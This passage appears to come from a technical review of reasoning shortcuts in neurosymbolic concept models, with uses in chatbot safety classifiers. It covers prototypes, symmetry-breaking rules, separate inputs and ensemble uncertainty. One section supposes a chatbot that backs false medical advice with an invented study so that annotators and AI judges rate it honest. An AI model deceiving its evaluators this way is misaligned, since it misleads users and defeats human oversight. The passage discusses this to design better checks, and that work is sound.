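This extension to human labels rests on argument rather than experiment. The nearest support comes from Marconato and colleagues, who warn that a flexible network may fit every concept label it receives and still be wrong about combinations that nobody labelled. Finding such a confusion by random checks would also be slow. If the affected answers make up 0.5% of the data, an expert would have to read about 600 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

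A deceived annotator can get every label for an answer wrong. Suppose a chatbot supports false medical advice with a study that doesn't exist. An annotator who believes it marks the answer as correct, helpful and honest. A good answer would receive the same labels, so any rule that flagged these labels would flag good answers too. Giving each question to a different annotator wouldn't help if the answer persuades all of them.

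This is also an argument, although there is some evidence that persuasive answers can mislead AI judges and that judges can share errors. Persuasive answers misled the very small model in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, and members of the panel of nine made the same errors as each other.

A rule can expose the deception only if one of its labels comes from somewhere other than the annotator's impression. For example, a developer could require that every study cited in a "correct" answer exist. Someone would have to search for each study, but the false answer would then break the rule.

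### A few verified labels

One verified example per concept can remove most shortcuts in simple tasks. Andolfi and Giunchiglia use such examples as prototypes. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and assigns a new image the concept of the prototype whose numbers are closest. Training then has to satisfy the rules while keeping similar images together.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use prototypes to choose among the solutions that the rules allow. If two digits add up to 10, for instance, there are nine possible pairs, and the method favours those that look most like the labelled examples. Both studies compared concept accuracy with a method that had no labelled examples:

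| Task | Source | No examples | One per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from their sums | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 8% | 97% |
| Shapes and colours | Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 39% | 94% |
| Digits from their sums | Galván-López and colleagues | 27% | 96% |
| Digits in small sudokus | Galván-López and colleagues | 32% | 99% |

People labelled only ten images for the ten digits, but the examples have to cover the concepts. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one shape or colour without an example, the F-score for concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and with two missing it fell to 0.42. In another test on digits, they labelled every 4 and every 9 but no other digit, and none of the three methods had an F-score above 0.22.

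Real driving scenes were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images, a total of 2,646 yes-or-no judgements. The F-score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the variation between runs was about as large as the score itself.

Takemura and colleagues also calculate how many labels are needed in theory. With r concepts and n mappings allowed by the rules, identifying the right mapping takes at least log n / log r labels, rounded up. For the four harm categories, this minimum is three, which is also enough because the last category follows by elimination.

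These savings depend on the network treating all examples of a concept alike. A verified example of ordinary self-harm instructions may be little help with instructions in coded slang, which the network could treat quite differently. A developer would then need verified examples of each kind of answer within a concept, and would have to know which kinds exist.

### Rules that break the symmetry

Adding a rule can also separate two concepts. In the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights can't occur together. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, the swapped network will predict both a red light and a green light, which breaks the rule. This requires no concept labels, but someone has to find a true rule that treats the confused concepts differently, and the training data must include scenes where confusing them would break it.

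It is easy to get such a rule wrong. In another of their examples, a network sees images of 4 and 5 labeled with the sum 9, and of 3 and 2 labeled with the sum 5. They state that also labeling each pair with its product, 20 or 6, leaves only the correct mapping. But sums and products don't depend on order, so the network could still swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both. Including the correct one, four mappings fit both labels. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would leave only the correct mapping.

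Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that automatically searches for such leftover alternative mappings. The search took about half a second at most on their eight tasks. When it finds a mapping, a repair program fixes the meaning of a single output and searches again.

Four tasks involving digits needed only one or two such additions. A driving task with 21 outputs needed 21, so the original rules had saved no work. The repair failed on a second driving task. The researchers used only a few artificial examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Each addition, much like a verified label, also needs a person who knows what the output should mean.

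Takemura and Inoue's logic-programming method uses the rules more directly. It gives each possible statement about the images, such as "the first is a 2 and the second is a 3", its own entry in a matrix, so when a rule fails, training can correct the predictions responsible.

One experiment used the digits 0 to 4. At first the network was trained on only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These fix 0 and 1, but the network could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 and still get every sum right. It identified 41% of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only one mapping that fits all the sums, yet accuracy rose only to 68%. Adding 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well raised it to 99.5%. A unique solution therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it. With the semantic loss, accuracy was only 27% even with all seven sums.

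The method needs no labels for individual digits in this test, but people must supply the rules and the extra sums. The rules can also contain much of the answer. In the paper's worked example, the rule for a total of 5 accepts only 2 and 3, although 1 and 4 also add up to 5. Takemura and Inoue tested the method only on images of digits. It did worse on a second collection, where it recognised 42% of the hidden sixes.

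### Separate inputs

Some shortcuts disappear if the network processes parts of the input separately. Suppose it receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts if the network processes the images together. If it applies the same classifier to each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is to classify every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

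Giving each head a different part of the input requires no concept labels, but it works only if the input can be divided. A developer could give the "harmful request" head only the request and the "full refusal" head only the answer, although some refusals are hard to recognise without the request. This doesn't work for violence and self-harm, because both heads need the whole answer. Training the heads one at a time doesn't solve the problem either if their labels contain the same mistake.

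### Uncertainty estimates

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to find out which concepts it affects. BEARS, a method from Marconato and colleagues, trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently. One network might call pedestrians red lights while another calls red lights pedestrians. If the networks disagree about a concept, the rules and data don't determine its meaning.

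BEARS needs no concept labels. Its main requirement is computing power for several networks, and five to ten are usually enough. It doesn't correct the concepts, but people can use it to choose which ones to label. In experiments, this worked better than relying on the uncertainty of a single ordinary network.

Ordinary heads express this uncertainty poorly. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a network should give equal probability to concepts that the data cannot tell apart, such as 50% each for violence and self-harm when an answer must be one or the other. But two heads that each independently predict 50% also imply a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither, which the rules forbid. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Using a single network,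 it matches or improves on BEARS.

Comparing networks can reveal a labeling error only if the training labels let the networks learn different answers. If every annotator marks dangerous challenges as violence, all the networks will probably learn the same mistake and agree. Verified labels can also be wrong, since an expert who believes the invented medical study would give the network a wrong example to learn from.
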